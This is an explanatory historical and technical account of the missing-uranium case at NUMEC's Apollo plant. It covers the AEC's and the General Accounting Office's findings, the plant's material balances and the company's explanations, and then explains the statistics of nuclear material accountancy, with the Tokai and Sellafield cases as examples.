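NUMEC argued that it could not have kept all its scrap separate by contract. It recovered uranium by dissolving the scrap and passing the solution through a solvent, which picked up the uranium and left the impurities behind. The equipment needed to be nearly full of uranium before it worked properly, and the first and last material from each run needed further treatment. NUMEC therefore fed in scrap from different jobs one after another without emptying the equipment. Many of these jobs involved less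 than a kilogram. Separating them completely would have meant washing out the equipment between jobs and losing more uranium in the washings.

The company did measure each job's scrap after dissolving it. It then divided the recovered uranium among the jobs in proportion to what each had put in, and charged each one an estimated share of the losses. It told the General Accounting Office that anything stricter was "physically and economically impracticable, if not impossible". The AEC later came close to agreeing. By 1967 it allowed companies to mix scrap without approval once they had dissolved and measured it.

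This explains well why NUMEC could not trace a particular gram through scrap recovery, but not the missing labels, the incomplete ledgers or the fourteen months without an inventory. NUMEC had also signed contracts that prohibited mixing. It claimed that the AEC had never accused it of unauthorised mixing, but Oak Ridge had called the practice a contract violation in a letter of April 1964. NUMEC itself had brought the practice to Oak Ridge's attention.

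NUMEC also complained, in January 1967, that an AEC survey team had assessed its latest inventory by new, experimental criteria without telling the company beforehand. The General Accounting Office made the broader criticism that the AEC had never given NUMEC a clear definition of an adequate system and had reviewed the company by criteria it might not have known. The surveys support this criticism, since the AEC's offices disagreed about which standard to apply. But NUMEC did not need a formal standard to understand the letter of October 1962, which specified the ledgers it should set up.

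NUMEC answered the charge that the AEC had repeatedly asked for the same improvement by saying that its processes kept changing, which made tracing losses to a particular part of the plant a "continuously moving target". The General Accounting Office agreed that accounting systems have to change, but thought NUMEC should have anticipated this and updated its own.

### The AEC as customer and regulator

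Congress had asked the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry as well as regulate it. A director of regulation oversaw licensing, while the general manager was responsible for the AEC's operations, contracts and promotional work. NUMEC dealt with both branches because it held a licence and AEC contracts. In 1966 Hollingsworth acknowledged that the branches had overlapping responsibilities for accountability and security at such plants, and said AEC officials were studying how to divide them.

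The division led to different findings at Apollo. Inspectors from the regulatory branch found some breaches of health and safety rules but no safeguards problems. Over the same years, survey teams from the general manager's side repeatedly found NUMEC's accounts inadequate. The regulators had little to enforce because the 1955 rules required so little accounting. The survey teams understood the problem better, but they worked for the branch that was also buying NUMEC's services.

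According to the Atomic Energy Commission's record of its August 1965 meeting, the chairman suggested billing NUMEC immediately. He also worried that a competitor might complain that its higher bid for the Astronuclear job would have covered the cost of recovering all the scrap. NUMEC's side warned that an early settlement would force the company to give up private orders. In response to a similar concern about NUMEC's other business, Commissioner Gerald Tape said it was more important for the company to be able to say with confidence where the uranium was.

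There is some evidence that the AEC's wish to support industry made it more lenient. The New York office wanted to judge NUMEC by business standards, and Oak Ridge let the company delay an audit even after threatening to cut off its uranium. But the harshest criticism of NUMEC in 1962 came from a headquarters division on the general manager's side, and in 1965 the AEC insisted on full payment. The 1955 policy probably did more harm than the conflict between supporting industry and regulating it. A separate regulator under the same policy would also have had no accounting standards to enforce, and it would have lacked the contracts that gave the AEC its best grounds for making demands.

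### The General Accounting Office's verdict

In September 1966 the Joint Committee asked the General Accounting Office to review the case, and it received the report the following June. By then the AEC had begun to replace the 1955 policy. The auditors found no evidence of diversion but could not trace the uranium, so they looked into why neither the AEC nor NUMEC had detected the loss in time or been able to explain it.

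The General Accounting Office considered the "ultimate or underlying" cause to be the system that grew out of the AEC's decision to rely on the value of the material and on criminal penalties. NUMEC had proposed similar wording in its comments on a draft, suggesting that financial responsibility had "failed to provide the expected incentive" for adequate internal controls. This wording suited NUMEC because it moved some of the blame to the AEC, but it was also an admission from one of the businesses whose prudence the AEC had relied on.

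The policy cannot by itself explain why NUMEC lost so much. Hollingsworth told the Joint Committee that four other companies that processed enriched uranium had total losses of 0.28 to 0.61 percent of what they had received. NUMEC lost 1.21 percent. Part of the difference may have come from NUMEC's unusual work, which included processes that no company had tried on a commercial scale. The figures are consistent with the auditors' narrower conclusion that the policy had left the AEC unable to find out what was happening at a plant with high losses.

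The General Accounting Office named as "proximate causes" the lack of definite criteria for NUMEC's accounting system and of an effective way to make the company improve it. The AEC had relied on encouragement and suggestions when, in the auditors' view, it should have stationed inspectors at the plant. Detailed surveys had found serious weaknesses, short visits had produced compliments, and the next detailed survey had found similar weaknesses. The auditors also blamed NUMEC for not making a sustained effort, since its own records should have shown that the system was not working. The AEC had asked NUMEC in October 1960 for controls to show where in the plant it was losing uranium, and was still recommending improvements to them in January 1967.

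## How the 1965 shortage was calculated

In November 1965, an AEC survey team calculated that NUMEC could not explain the loss of 93.8 kilograms of U-235 from its Apollo plant since the plant opened in 1957. A year later, the final account for the Astronuclear contract showed a shortage of 67 kilograms on that job alone. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the uranium twice.

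### The balance for the whole plant

The survey team added up all the U-235 that NUMEC had received by October 31, 1965, then subtracted what it had shipped and what was still in the plant:

**14,693 kg received − 13,993 kg shipped − 522 kg on hand = 178 kg**

The Atomic Energy Commission called the 178 kilograms NUMEC's "cumulative loss". The term covered both uranium that had left by a known route, such as waste water, and uranium whose loss nobody could explain. The calculation used only the uranium that had crossed the plant's boundary and the uranium there at the end, so it did not depend on NUMEC's unreliable records of movements inside the plant.

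NUMEC had reported losses of 149 kilograms over the same period, 29 kilograms less than the team found. The company told the General Accounting Office that the difference did not mean its reports had been wrong. Its last report based on a physical inventory was more than six months old, and the company had kept processing uranium since then.

The figures for receipts and shipments came from transfer forms signed by both parties. The inventory was less certain. About 77 percent of the items on it held only 12 percent of the U-235, because many were low-grade residues such as ash and sludge. NUMEC had also stored 731 used air filters, and 704 of them were not on its inventory. The team estimated their contents by counting the gamma rays that U-235 emits and comparing the counts with those from two prepared standards. This gave about 6.5 kilograms for all the filters. As a check, the government's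 Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge recovered the uranium from 22 of them, and its total was close to the estimate from the gamma counts.

Douglas George, who ran the AEC's nuclear materials division, acknowledged to NUMEC that the residues might contain 5 to 10 kilograms more or less than the inventory showed. Any such error would change the 178 kilograms by the same amount.

### Known losses

The team then estimated how much U-235 had left by routes it could identify.

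| Route | U-235 (kg) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste | 58.0 | NUMEC's logs of waste-tank samples |
| Stack gas | 14.0 | An average level of radioactivity in the exhaust air |
| Clothing, shoes and laundry | 5.0 | Experience at Y-12 |
| Vault fire, February 1963 | 3.0 | NUMEC's records |
| Soil from the 1963 burial pit | 2.2 | Soil samples and the size of the pit |
| Stored waste containing beryllium | 2.0 | Samples from about 1,500 drums |
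| **Total** | **84.2** | |

Subtracting these losses from 178 kilograms left 93.8 kilograms unaccounted for, or 0.64 percent of everything NUMEC had received. The searchable text of the scanned survey report in places gives the stack gas loss as 16 kilograms, but the team's total adds up only if the figure is 14.

All six entries are estimates, although most start from some measurement. NUMEC discharged several thousand gallons of liquid waste a day, usually with less than one part per million of uranium, and had logged the results of its waste samples since July 1960. The team asked NUMEC to convert the logs into grams of U-235 and tested the result. To turn radioactivity into weight, the team had to assume an average enrichment for the waste. The estimate came to 54 kilograms, and the team added 4 kilograms for the years before the logs began.

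Soil samples from the burial pit contained about two parts per million of U-235. The team multiplied this by the volume of the pit and of the ten inches of earth below it, about 600 cubic metres in all. NUMEC had no records of uranium in its laundry, so the team estimated losses on clothing from Y-12's figures for how much uranium each employee carried out on clothes and shoes.

The team thought its total for known losses was conservative. NUMEC took its waste samples from a point 10 to 20 percent of the way up the tank, and the liquid was usually cloudy, so solids may have settled below the sampling point. The team thought liquid waste might have carried away as much as 15 kilograms more than its estimate. AEC inspectors also noticed that NUMEC did not sample some stacks at times when losses were likely to be unusually high. If losses were larger than the team estimated, the unexplained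 shortage was smaller than 93.8 kilograms. But most of the evidence for the known losses came from NUMEC's own records, and the AEC had no independent record of what had gone into the river over eight years.

### Enriched and highly enriched uranium

The survey covered all the enriched uranium on Apollo's books, including material for ordinary power reactors, but later writers often describe the whole shortage as highly enriched uranium. For example, Cochran and Tamplin (1977), speaking for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, referred to "some 94 kg of highly-enriched uranium" in *Testimony Before the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs*.

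The 93.8 kilograms is the weight of the U-235 alone. If all of it was in uranium enriched to 93 percent, about 101 kilograms of weapon-usable uranium was missing. If it was in uranium enriched to 3 percent, it was spread through more than three tonnes of material that nobody could make into a bomb without further enrichment. NUMEC handled both high-enriched and low-enriched uranium. Between October 1958 and February 1959, it shipped about 3,650 kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.5 percent to France. The shipment contained 55 kilograms of U-235, nearly as much as NUMEC later failed to return under the Astronuclear contract, but at that enrichment it was useless for weapons.

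The Atomic Energy Commission's team did not break down the 93.8 kilograms by enrichment and could not reliably assign losses to particular contracts. Nobody has shown that all of the missing uranium was highly enriched, but a large part of it probably was, because the uranium for the Astronuclear contract was 93 percent U-235 and NUMEC never returned all of it.

### The Astronuclear account

NUMEC made its last delivery of finished product to the Westinghouse laboratory in August 1964, then worked on experimental material that the laboratory decided in October it could not use. The contract required NUMEC to return or pay for its leftover uranium by the end of April 1965. The final balance, which the General Accounting Office drew up as of November 1966, was as follows:

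| | Uranium (kg) | Average enrichment (%) | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,086.9 | 93.2 | 1,012.5 |
| Delivered as product | 765.1 | 93.1 | 712.5 |
| **Due back** | **321.9** | **93.2** | **300.0** |
| Returned by December 22, 1965 | 231.0 | 89.6 | 206.9 |
| Returned in the following 11 months | 159.6 | about 16 | 26.0 |
| **Total returned** | **390.6** | **59.6** | **232.9** |
| **Difference** | **68.8 too much** | | **67.0 short** |

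NUMEC returned about 69 kilograms more uranium than it owed, but 67 kilograms less U-235, so an account kept only in kilograms of uranium would have shown a surplus. The two figures differ because much of the uranium it returned was less enriched than what it had received. A kilogram of the original uranium contained about 930 grams of U-235, while a kilogram of the last batches contained about 160.

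No ordinary chemical process at Apollo could have lowered the enrichment. Someone must have mixed the Astronuclear uranium with less enriched uranium, returned other uranium in its place, or done both. At least 69 kilograms of the uranium NUMEC returned must have come from outside the contract.

The 67 kilograms is therefore what NUMEC still owed on the account. The amount of Astronuclear uranium that had actually disappeared could have been larger, because any U-235 in the uranium from other jobs reduced what NUMEC owed on this one. It could also have been smaller if NUMEC had sent some Astronuclear uranium back under other contracts and received credit for it there.

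Estimates of the shortage rose as NUMEC processed the remaining scrap, from 53 kilograms in the AEC's inventory of April 1965 to 61 in the November survey. In November, NUMEC still owed about 93 kilograms, and the survey team credited it with about 32 kilograms in residues, filters and waste. NUMEC returned only 26 kilograms over the next year, which raised the estimate from 61 to 67. If those 26 kilograms came from the material the team had counted, the team had overestimated the uranium in it by about 6 kilograms, and the plant's cumulative loss was about 6 kilograms higher than 178.

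### The settlement

On November 23, 1965, NUMEC agreed to settle within a year for all the uranium it still owed under the contract, about 94 kilograms of U-235 valued at $1,134,849. This amount is close to the plant-wide shortage of 93.8 kilograms only by coincidence, since NUMEC still had part of the 94 kilograms in the plant.

NUMEC returned uranium worth about $301,000 and paid about $834,000 for the rest, including $74,000 that Westinghouse withheld from its contract payments. It also paid about $68,900 in use charges and $25,800 in interest, for a total of about $928,700 in cash. The $929,000 that some writers give as the price of the missing uranium therefore includes about $95,000 that NUMEC paid for keeping the material past the free period.

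The General Accounting Office thought the settlement reasonably protected the government's financial interest. It noted that the AEC could have collected at most another $9,400 by charging interest from April 1965 instead of the lower use charge. It also noted that NUMEC might have gained from postponing payment for losses on earlier jobs, though nobody could calculate how much.

### The burial pits

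Zalman Shapiro's first explanation was that the uranium was in waste NUMEC had buried. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's notes of the August 1965 meeting, workers had cleaned the equipment with many paper tissues and thrown them into drums. NUMEC's health physicists had told Shapiro that the drums contained too little uranium to matter. He now estimated that the company had buried 27,000 pounds of such waste, and said that each tissue might hold a gram of U-235.

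Shapiro's own figures made this difficult to believe. He said that NUMEC ran three shifts a day, with eight attendants on each, and mentioned about three tissues. If every attendant used three tissues per shift, and each tissue held a full gram, the plant would have thrown away 72 grams a day. At that rate, discarding the missing 52 kilograms would have taken about two years, but NUMEC signed the contract in September 1962 and had stopped burying such waste by April 1964.

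He did have some evidence that the waste contained valuable uranium. Since April 1964, NUMEC had burned 17,000 pounds of similar waste and recovered uranium worth $111,000 from the ash. But the recovered uranium's average enrichment was only 10 percent, and Shapiro agreed that it was not relevant to the missing material.

In the autumn of 1965, AEC staff watched NUMEC dig up the pits it had filled in 1962 and 1963. Machines lifted out the waste, and workers sorted it by hand. The 1962 pit yielded 300 grams of U-235. By mid-November, NUMEC had burned about a fifth of the combustible waste from the 1963 pit and recovered about 1.1 kilograms, from which the survey team estimated a total of 5.5 kilograms. The company eventually recovered about 7.4 kilograms from the pits and returned it to the AEC. Even with the 2.2 kilograms in the soil, this was less than a fifth of what Shapiro had expected.

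NUMEC's estimate for its air filters was also too high. The Atomic Energy Commission (1966) told the Joint Committee that the company had assumed about 31 grams of U-235 per filter. At that rate, the 731 stored filters would have held almost 23 kilograms, over three times what the survey team found.

The company may have made the opposite mistake with liquid waste. In August, Shapiro said no more than 1.5 kilograms could have reached the river in the liquid left over from uranium recovery. Three months later, the survey team put losses in all the plant's liquid waste since 1957 at 58 kilograms. The figures cover different waste streams and probably different periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. But Commissioner James Ramey had already suggested to Shapiro that NUMEC's records might be wrong, and the survey gave him good reason to doubt them.

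### Dust and repeated processing

In December 1965, after the pits had yielded so little, NUMEC gave the AEC a longer explanation in a letter that the General Accounting Office reprinted. NUMEC began by explaining why the work was difficult. Westinghouse wanted tiny carbon-coated spheres of uranium carbide as fuel for a nuclear rocket, and nobody had made them on a production scale before.

NUMEC converted uranium hexafluoride to oxide, mixed the oxide with graphite and a binder, pressed and heated the mixture, and crushed it. It then melted the material into carbide with an electric arc, ground the carbide to the right size, melted the particles into spheres in a plasma torch, and coated them in a furnace. NUMEC called this "an extremely dirty and dusty process". A Westinghouse official confirmed that there was no comparable work against which to judge NUMEC's losses.

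By NUMEC's count, 542 kilograms of uranium, about half of what it had received, went through scrap recovery at some point because it had not become acceptable product. More uranium could be lost each time the material was processed again. NUMEC thought it "not inconceivable" that it had lost up to 30 kilograms, or 3 percent, in processing. It acknowledged that this would not explain the whole shortage, which was then about 6 percent of the uranium supplied.

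The Atomic Energy Commission's team accepted that a loss of this size might be reasonable, but pointed out that some of the dust should have collected in the air filters, on the walls of the glove boxes, or in liquid and combustible waste, where NUMEC could have measured it. The team measured the filters and found much less in them than NUMEC had assumed. The explanation remains plausible for part of the loss, but NUMEC had no measurements to support the figure of 30 kilograms.

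### Scrap losses charged to the wrong contract

NUMEC's other main argument was that it had underestimated its losses in recovering uranium from scrap. Because it mixed scrap from many jobs, it closed each account by assuming a loss of about 1.5 percent of the U-235. In 1965, it processed two large jobs separately for the first time. It lost 4.1 percent of the U-235 on one and about 3.0 percent on the other, or 3.5 percent overall.

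If the true loss had always been 3.5 percent, then for every 100 kilograms of U-235 in scrap, NUMEC had made up its returns with 2 kilograms belonging to other customers, which moved the shortage to whichever accounts were still open. NUMEC argued that the hidden losses from its other contracts had accumulated in the Astronuclear contract because it stayed open longest.

NUMEC applied the higher rate to its earlier work. Between 1960 and 1963, it had processed scrap containing about 1,020 kilograms of U-235 for other contracts and had declared losses of about 15 kilograms. At 3.5 percent, the losses would have been about 36 kilograms. The company concluded that up to 21 kilograms of the Astronuclear shortage could have been lost on other jobs.

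It also gave two examples of uranium that might have gone back under the wrong contract. In July 1963, it set aside oxide containing 24.5 kilograms of U-235 because the enrichment had fallen slightly. According to its records, only 19.8 kilograms of this went back to the AEC under the Astronuclear contract.

The other example was an accident in October 1963. An operator put trays of depleted uranium, which contains less U-235 than natural uranium, into a furnace that was also processing Astronuclear material. Another worker, who hadn't been told about the trays, took over and treated everything that came out as 93 percent enriched. The accident spoiled about 2.5 kilograms of Astronuclear material. According to NUMEC's internal memo, nobody had filled in a transfer form or given the operator written instructions. The company found no record of later returning this uranium under the Astronuclear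 contract.

The survey team thought it highly probable that Astronuclear uranium had gone to other contracts in these ways. The final balance also supports this, since NUMEC certainly returned uranium from other sources under the Astronuclear contract. The amount is much less certain. The 3.5 percent rate came from only two jobs, one of which NUMEC had not finished accounting for, and the company applied it to work done up to five years earlier. Even if NUMEC lost the full 30 kilograms in processing and another 21 through underestimated scrap losses, 16 of the 67 kilograms remain unexplained.

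### Deliveries to Westinghouse

Shapiro had also suggested that the missing uranium might already be at Westinghouse. He told the commissioners that the two laboratories agreed exactly on the uranium content of only two lots in a hundred, and that some results differed by up to 5 percent. If NUMEC had consistently understated its deliveries, it would have shipped uranium it received no credit for.

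The AEC could test the claim that NUMEC had understated the U-235 in its deliveries more thoroughly than any of the company's other explanations, and the evidence did not support it. To account for 61 kilograms, the understatement would have had to average almost 9 percent. But the survey team had found that the differences between the two laboratories' results nearly cancelled out over the whole series. In a detailed comparison of 75 batches, the team also found that NUMEC's average uranium reading was about 0.2 percent higher than the other laboratory's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it was a real bias, NUMEC had slightly overstated its deliveries, and correcting the error would have made the shortage larger. Both laboratories had also checked their methods against certified standards.

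### What the explanations leave open

Charging losses to the wrong contract can explain the shortage in the Astronuclear account but not the plant-wide shortage. The calculation for the whole plant ignored contracts, so moving uranium from one customer's account to another would not have changed the 178 kilograms. If NUMEC's scrap losses were higher than it had declared, they would explain part of the 93.8 kilograms only if the extra uranium had left in waste that the survey team had underestimated, or was still stuck in the plant.

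The team identified liquid waste as one likely place where uranium was lost. 15 kilograms might have left this way without appearing in the samples, which would still leave almost 79 kilograms unaccounted for. Uranium could also have collected in pipes and on the building itself, and crews found more uranium when they dismantled the plant years later.

In February 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission thought underestimated losses were the most probable explanation, but acknowledged that it could not rule out theft. Its *Information on Missing Special Nuclear Material* (1973), a short reply to a congressional inquiry, was more definite. It attributed the shortage to underestimated discards and burials and to uranium held up in equipment, piping and filters, but cited no new measurements.

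The General Accounting Office was more cautious in 1967. Its auditors thought the evidence suggested that the losses had occurred over several years, but they could not determine whether the uranium missing from the Astronuclear contract had been lost on that job or on others.

NUMEC continued to lose uranium after the survey. By the end of 1966, it had reported losing about 260 kilograms of U-235 since 1957, out of about 21,750 kilograms received. Its reported losses had grown by about 82 kilograms in the fourteen months since the survey's figures, or about 1.2 percent of the 7,060 or so kilograms it received in that time, almost the same rate as before. NUMEC attributed nearly all of the increase to the large quantities it had processed in those months.

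The similar rate is some evidence that high losses were normal at Apollo, because the AEC was now watching the plant more closely. An Oak Ridge inspector had observed scrap recovery on selected shifts from November 1965 to February 1966. But the 260 kilograms includes both known and unexplained losses, and it was probably too low. In January 1967, the AEC found that NUMEC had understated its losses since the survey, partly because it was still not reporting the uranium lost through its stacks and in its liquid waste.

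## How much theft measurement error can hide

A plant that handles uranium as powder, liquid and scrap almost never has a MUF of exactly zero, and the IAEA expects this. Staff weigh and analyse the material many times, and every result is slightly wrong. Some of the powder also stays in the equipment, where it is hard to measure. At a plant that handles only separate, countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem such as an accounting mistake.

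At a plant like Apollo, an auditor has to decide whether a shortage is larger than measurement error could plausibly produce. The standard statistical test for this works only if the auditor knows how large the errors are.

### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one measurement to the next. If a technician weighs the same can ten times, some readings will be high and others low, and their average will usually be closer to the true weight than a single reading. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same throughout a series of measurements. A scale that reads 0.5 percent high will do so every time, so weighing the can again does not help. The technician can estimate the bias by weighing a certified standard and correct for it, but some unknown bias will remain.

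The difference between random and systematic error becomes important when a plant handles large quantities. Suppose a plant receives 100 cylinders, each containing 20 kilograms of U-235, and the typical random error is 0.1 kilograms per cylinder. Because most of these errors cancel out, the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of cylinders, so it is ten times 0.1, or 1 kilogram. If the scale instead reads 0.1 kilograms too high for every cylinder, the total is wrong by 10 kilograms.

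Statisticians describe the typical size of an error by its standard deviation, written σ. If errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about 68 percent of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95 percent within two. The standard deviation of MUF combines the errors in all the terms of the material balance. If those errors are independent, the accountant squares each standard deviation, adds the squares and takes the square root:

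**σ of MUF = √(σ² opening inventory + σ² receipts + σ² shipments + σ² known losses + σ² closing inventory)**

For example, if the five standard deviations are 2, 6, 4, 1 and 3 kilograms, their squares add up to 66 and the standard deviation of MUF is about 8.1 kilograms. This is less than their sum of 16 because the errors are unlikely all to push MUF in the same direction. The largest error matters most, so halving the 6-kilogram error in receipts would reduce the result to 6.2 kilograms, while measuring the known losses perfectly would hardly change it.

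Systematic errors become more important as throughput rises. In *Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities* (1975), McSween, Johnston and colleagues modelled the large commercial plants that the industry then expected to build in the 1980s, including one for highly enriched uranium fuel. They concluded that systematic errors would limit the accuracy of those plants' accounts more than anything else.

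### The smallest detectable loss

An auditor first has to choose how many false alarms to accept. If nothing is missing, MUF will vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ. An alarm set at 1.645σ will then go off falsely 5 percent of the time.

Now suppose someone has taken a quantity of uranium. MUF will vary around that quantity instead of zero. For 95 percent of results to exceed the alarm level, the stolen quantity must be a further 1.645σ above it:

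**Smallest loss detected 95 percent of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ**

To detect the loss of 25 kilograms of U-235 this reliably, a plant needs a standard deviation of no more than 25 ÷ 3.29, or 7.6 kilograms. It would set its alarm at about 12.5 kilograms. The chance of an alarm would then depend on the amount missing:

| U-235 missing (kg) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 16% |
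| 10 | 37% |
| 12.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 25 | 95% |

A stricter limit on false alarms makes theft harder to detect. If the auditor accepts only a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss they can detect 95 percent of the time rises to about 4σ. Lyman (2005), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that inspectors should accept more false alarms, because the public had accepted much stricter airport security after the September 2001 attacks. But false alarms interrupt production. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) warned in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that operators who get too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

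The same arithmetic shows why a MUF of zero does not prove that nothing was taken. If someone took 10 kilograms from the plant described above, there would still be a 9 percent chance that measurement errors would hide the whole loss and give a MUF of zero or below. A MUF of exactly zero would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only losses above 12.5 kilograms.

A thief who relies on measurement error does not need to falsify any records. The IAEA calls this kind of theft "diversion into MUF". It uses the term "MUF tuners" for unverified entries that could hide a theft, such as an inflated figure for waste.

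### The Apollo shortage

Nobody established the standard deviation of MUF at Apollo, so the test can only illustrate what might have happened there. The plant's shortage of 93.8 kilograms was 0.64 percent of the U-235 it had received. If the recorded receipts were 0.5 percent too high and all the other figures were correct, about 73 kilograms of the shortage never existed.

An error of this kind would have to affect one side of the balance much more than the other. If every receipt, shipment and inventory figure were 0.5 percent too high, the errors would nearly cancel, and the balance would be wrong by less than a kilogram. The bias could also have gone the other way, and if receipts were 0.5 percent too low, the true shortage was about 167 kilograms.

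The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to close its balance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, a figure it set in the 1970s from operating experience. For Apollo's eight years, treated as one balance, that would be 44 kilograms. The shortage would exceed the alarm level of about 73 kilograms and require an investigation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the alarm level would be about 121 kilograms, and the same shortage would not trigger an investigation. Either standard deviation is possible for a plant with so much poorly measured scrap.

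These calculations show that fairly small measurement errors could have produced much of the shortage, though not that such errors occurred. The size of the shortage alone therefore does not prove theft. The AEC's comparison of deliveries to Westinghouse found almost no bias, but those deliveries contained only about 5 percent of the U-235 that NUMEC had shipped.

### Slow theft

A thief can take 25 kilograms at once, which the IAEA calls "abrupt" diversion, or a little at a time, which it calls "protracted" diversion. An employee of a Russian plant stole a smaller quantity little by little in 1992.

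More frequent balances help most with abrupt theft, because less material passes through the plant between inventories, which leaves less measurement error to hide a loss. Suppose the plant in the table closes its accounts every month, and each monthly balance has a standard deviation of 2.5 kilograms. If it used a 5 percent false alarm rate each month, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5 percent, it would have to raise the monthly alarm level to about 6.6 kilograms. It would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of about 11 kilograms within a month. With an annual balance, the loss would have to be 25 kilograms for the same chance of detection, and the plant might not discover it until the end of the year.

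Separate monthly tests are bad at detecting slow theft. If someone took 2 kilograms every month, each test would have about a 3 percent chance of raising an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm over the year would be about one in three. The old annual test would have caught the same loss of 24 kilograms about 93 percent of the time.

The remedy is to test the results together as well as separately. One method is to keep a running total of monthly MUF. Errors in the inventories between months cancel out in this total, because one month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory. If the count at the end of June is 3 kilograms too high, MUF will be 3 kilograms too low in June and 3 kilograms too high in July.

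A sequential test applies a rule to the series after each new result. In one common version, the accountant subtracts a small allowance from each month's MUF, adds the remainder to a running score, and resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. A score above a set level triggers an alarm. With an allowance of 1 kilogram, the score tends to stay near zero if nothing is missing. If someone takes 2 kilograms a month, the score rises by an average of 1 kilogram a month until it triggers the alarm. The most powerful test depends on the theft's pattern, which the auditor does not know in advance, so statisticians have proposed running several tests side by side.

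None of these methods can distinguish a measurement bias that adds 1 kilogram to MUF every month from the theft of 1 kilogram a month, even with more months of data. To tell them apart, staff have to recalibrate the instruments or find the material. McSween and colleagues nevertheless recommended rules for cumulative error and for series of MUFs, because the American rules at the time limited the error only in single accounting periods.

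### The IAEA's goals

The IAEA's "significant quantity" depends on the material, and so does the time within which it aims to detect a diversion. These are the goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect an abrupt diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | The same | Three months |
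| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of U-235 | One year |

The deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, if it had already built and tested everything else. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days if the material starts as metal and one to three weeks if it starts as a compound such as oxide. The agency can set longer deadlines in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

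Under this standard, a loss of the Astronuclear uranium would have had to be detected within a month. The AEC completed a full balance for the plant thirteen months after the first large gap appeared in the contract's accounts.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

Later plants with much better instruments still had some of Apollo's problems. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, opened in 1988 and made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. According to Lyman, its operators soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. They built a system, with help from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, to measure this residue through the walls of the glove boxes, the sealed chambers in which staff handle plutonium.

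By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. The new system had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or roughly 10 kilograms for that amount, so even if all the missing plutonium appeared to be in the glove boxes, the IAEA could not exclude diversion of a significant quantity. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and recover the powder, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in May 1994.

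Japanese officials then said the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said, according to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator spent $100 million cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kilograms. This strongly supports the innocent explanation for most of the plutonium, although 10 kilograms is still more than a significant quantity.

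A separate plant at Tokai recovered plutonium from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. In January 2003 an official disclosed that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977, 206 kilograms less than originally estimated, as Dawn reported. By April the government had reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to discarded fuel tubes, and the IAEA endorsed the findings. Lyman questioned how such precise figures could come from waste that is so difficult to measure.

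### The leak at Sellafield

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel in acid and measured the solution in two large suspended tanks. The tanks swayed during operation, and after eleven years the movement cracked a feed pipe. Solution leaked into a sealed concrete cell from about July 2004 until April 2005. About 83,000 litres escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The plutonium amounted to twenty significant quantities.

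According to the operator's inquiry, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International, THORP's accountants compared the nuclear material they expected in each batch of fuel with the amount they measured, and normally found a difference of no more than 0.45 percent. In August 2004, the first batch affected by the leak had a difference of 0.59 percent, which did not worry the safeguards staff. On March 17, 2005, the next batch showed a difference of 3 percent. An independent check confirmed this, but staff suspected an error in the complicated calculations and the plant kept running. In mid-April, the final figures for the first and third batches were 3.9 and 9 percent. The operator then arranged a camera inspection, which found the leak on April 20.

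The accounts revealed the loss, but far too late to meet a one-month goal. Other evidence was available sooner. In August 2004 a sample from the bottom of the cell contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but the people making decisions did not receive the result. A gauge that measured the liquid level in the cell had given more than 100 low-level warnings in eight months and was later found stuck. All the staff interviewed by the inquiry had believed that such a large discrepancy must be a paperwork mistake.

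Near-real-time accountancy, in which a plant estimates its balance frequently without shutting down, was supposed to prevent such delays. According to Lyman, officials from the operator and Euratom had described THORP's system as "fully operational" in 2001. After the leak, the operator said in its review that its accounts were not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

### Can large plants meet the goals?

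In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated what losses an annual balance could detect at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning. Lyman relies on his result, as do Kuperman and colleagues. If measurement error in the balance had a standard deviation of 1 percent of throughput, the smallest loss it could detect 95 percent of the time would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than thirty significant quantities. Under the same assumptions, the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would have only about a 6 percent chance of raising an alarm, barely above the false alarm rate.

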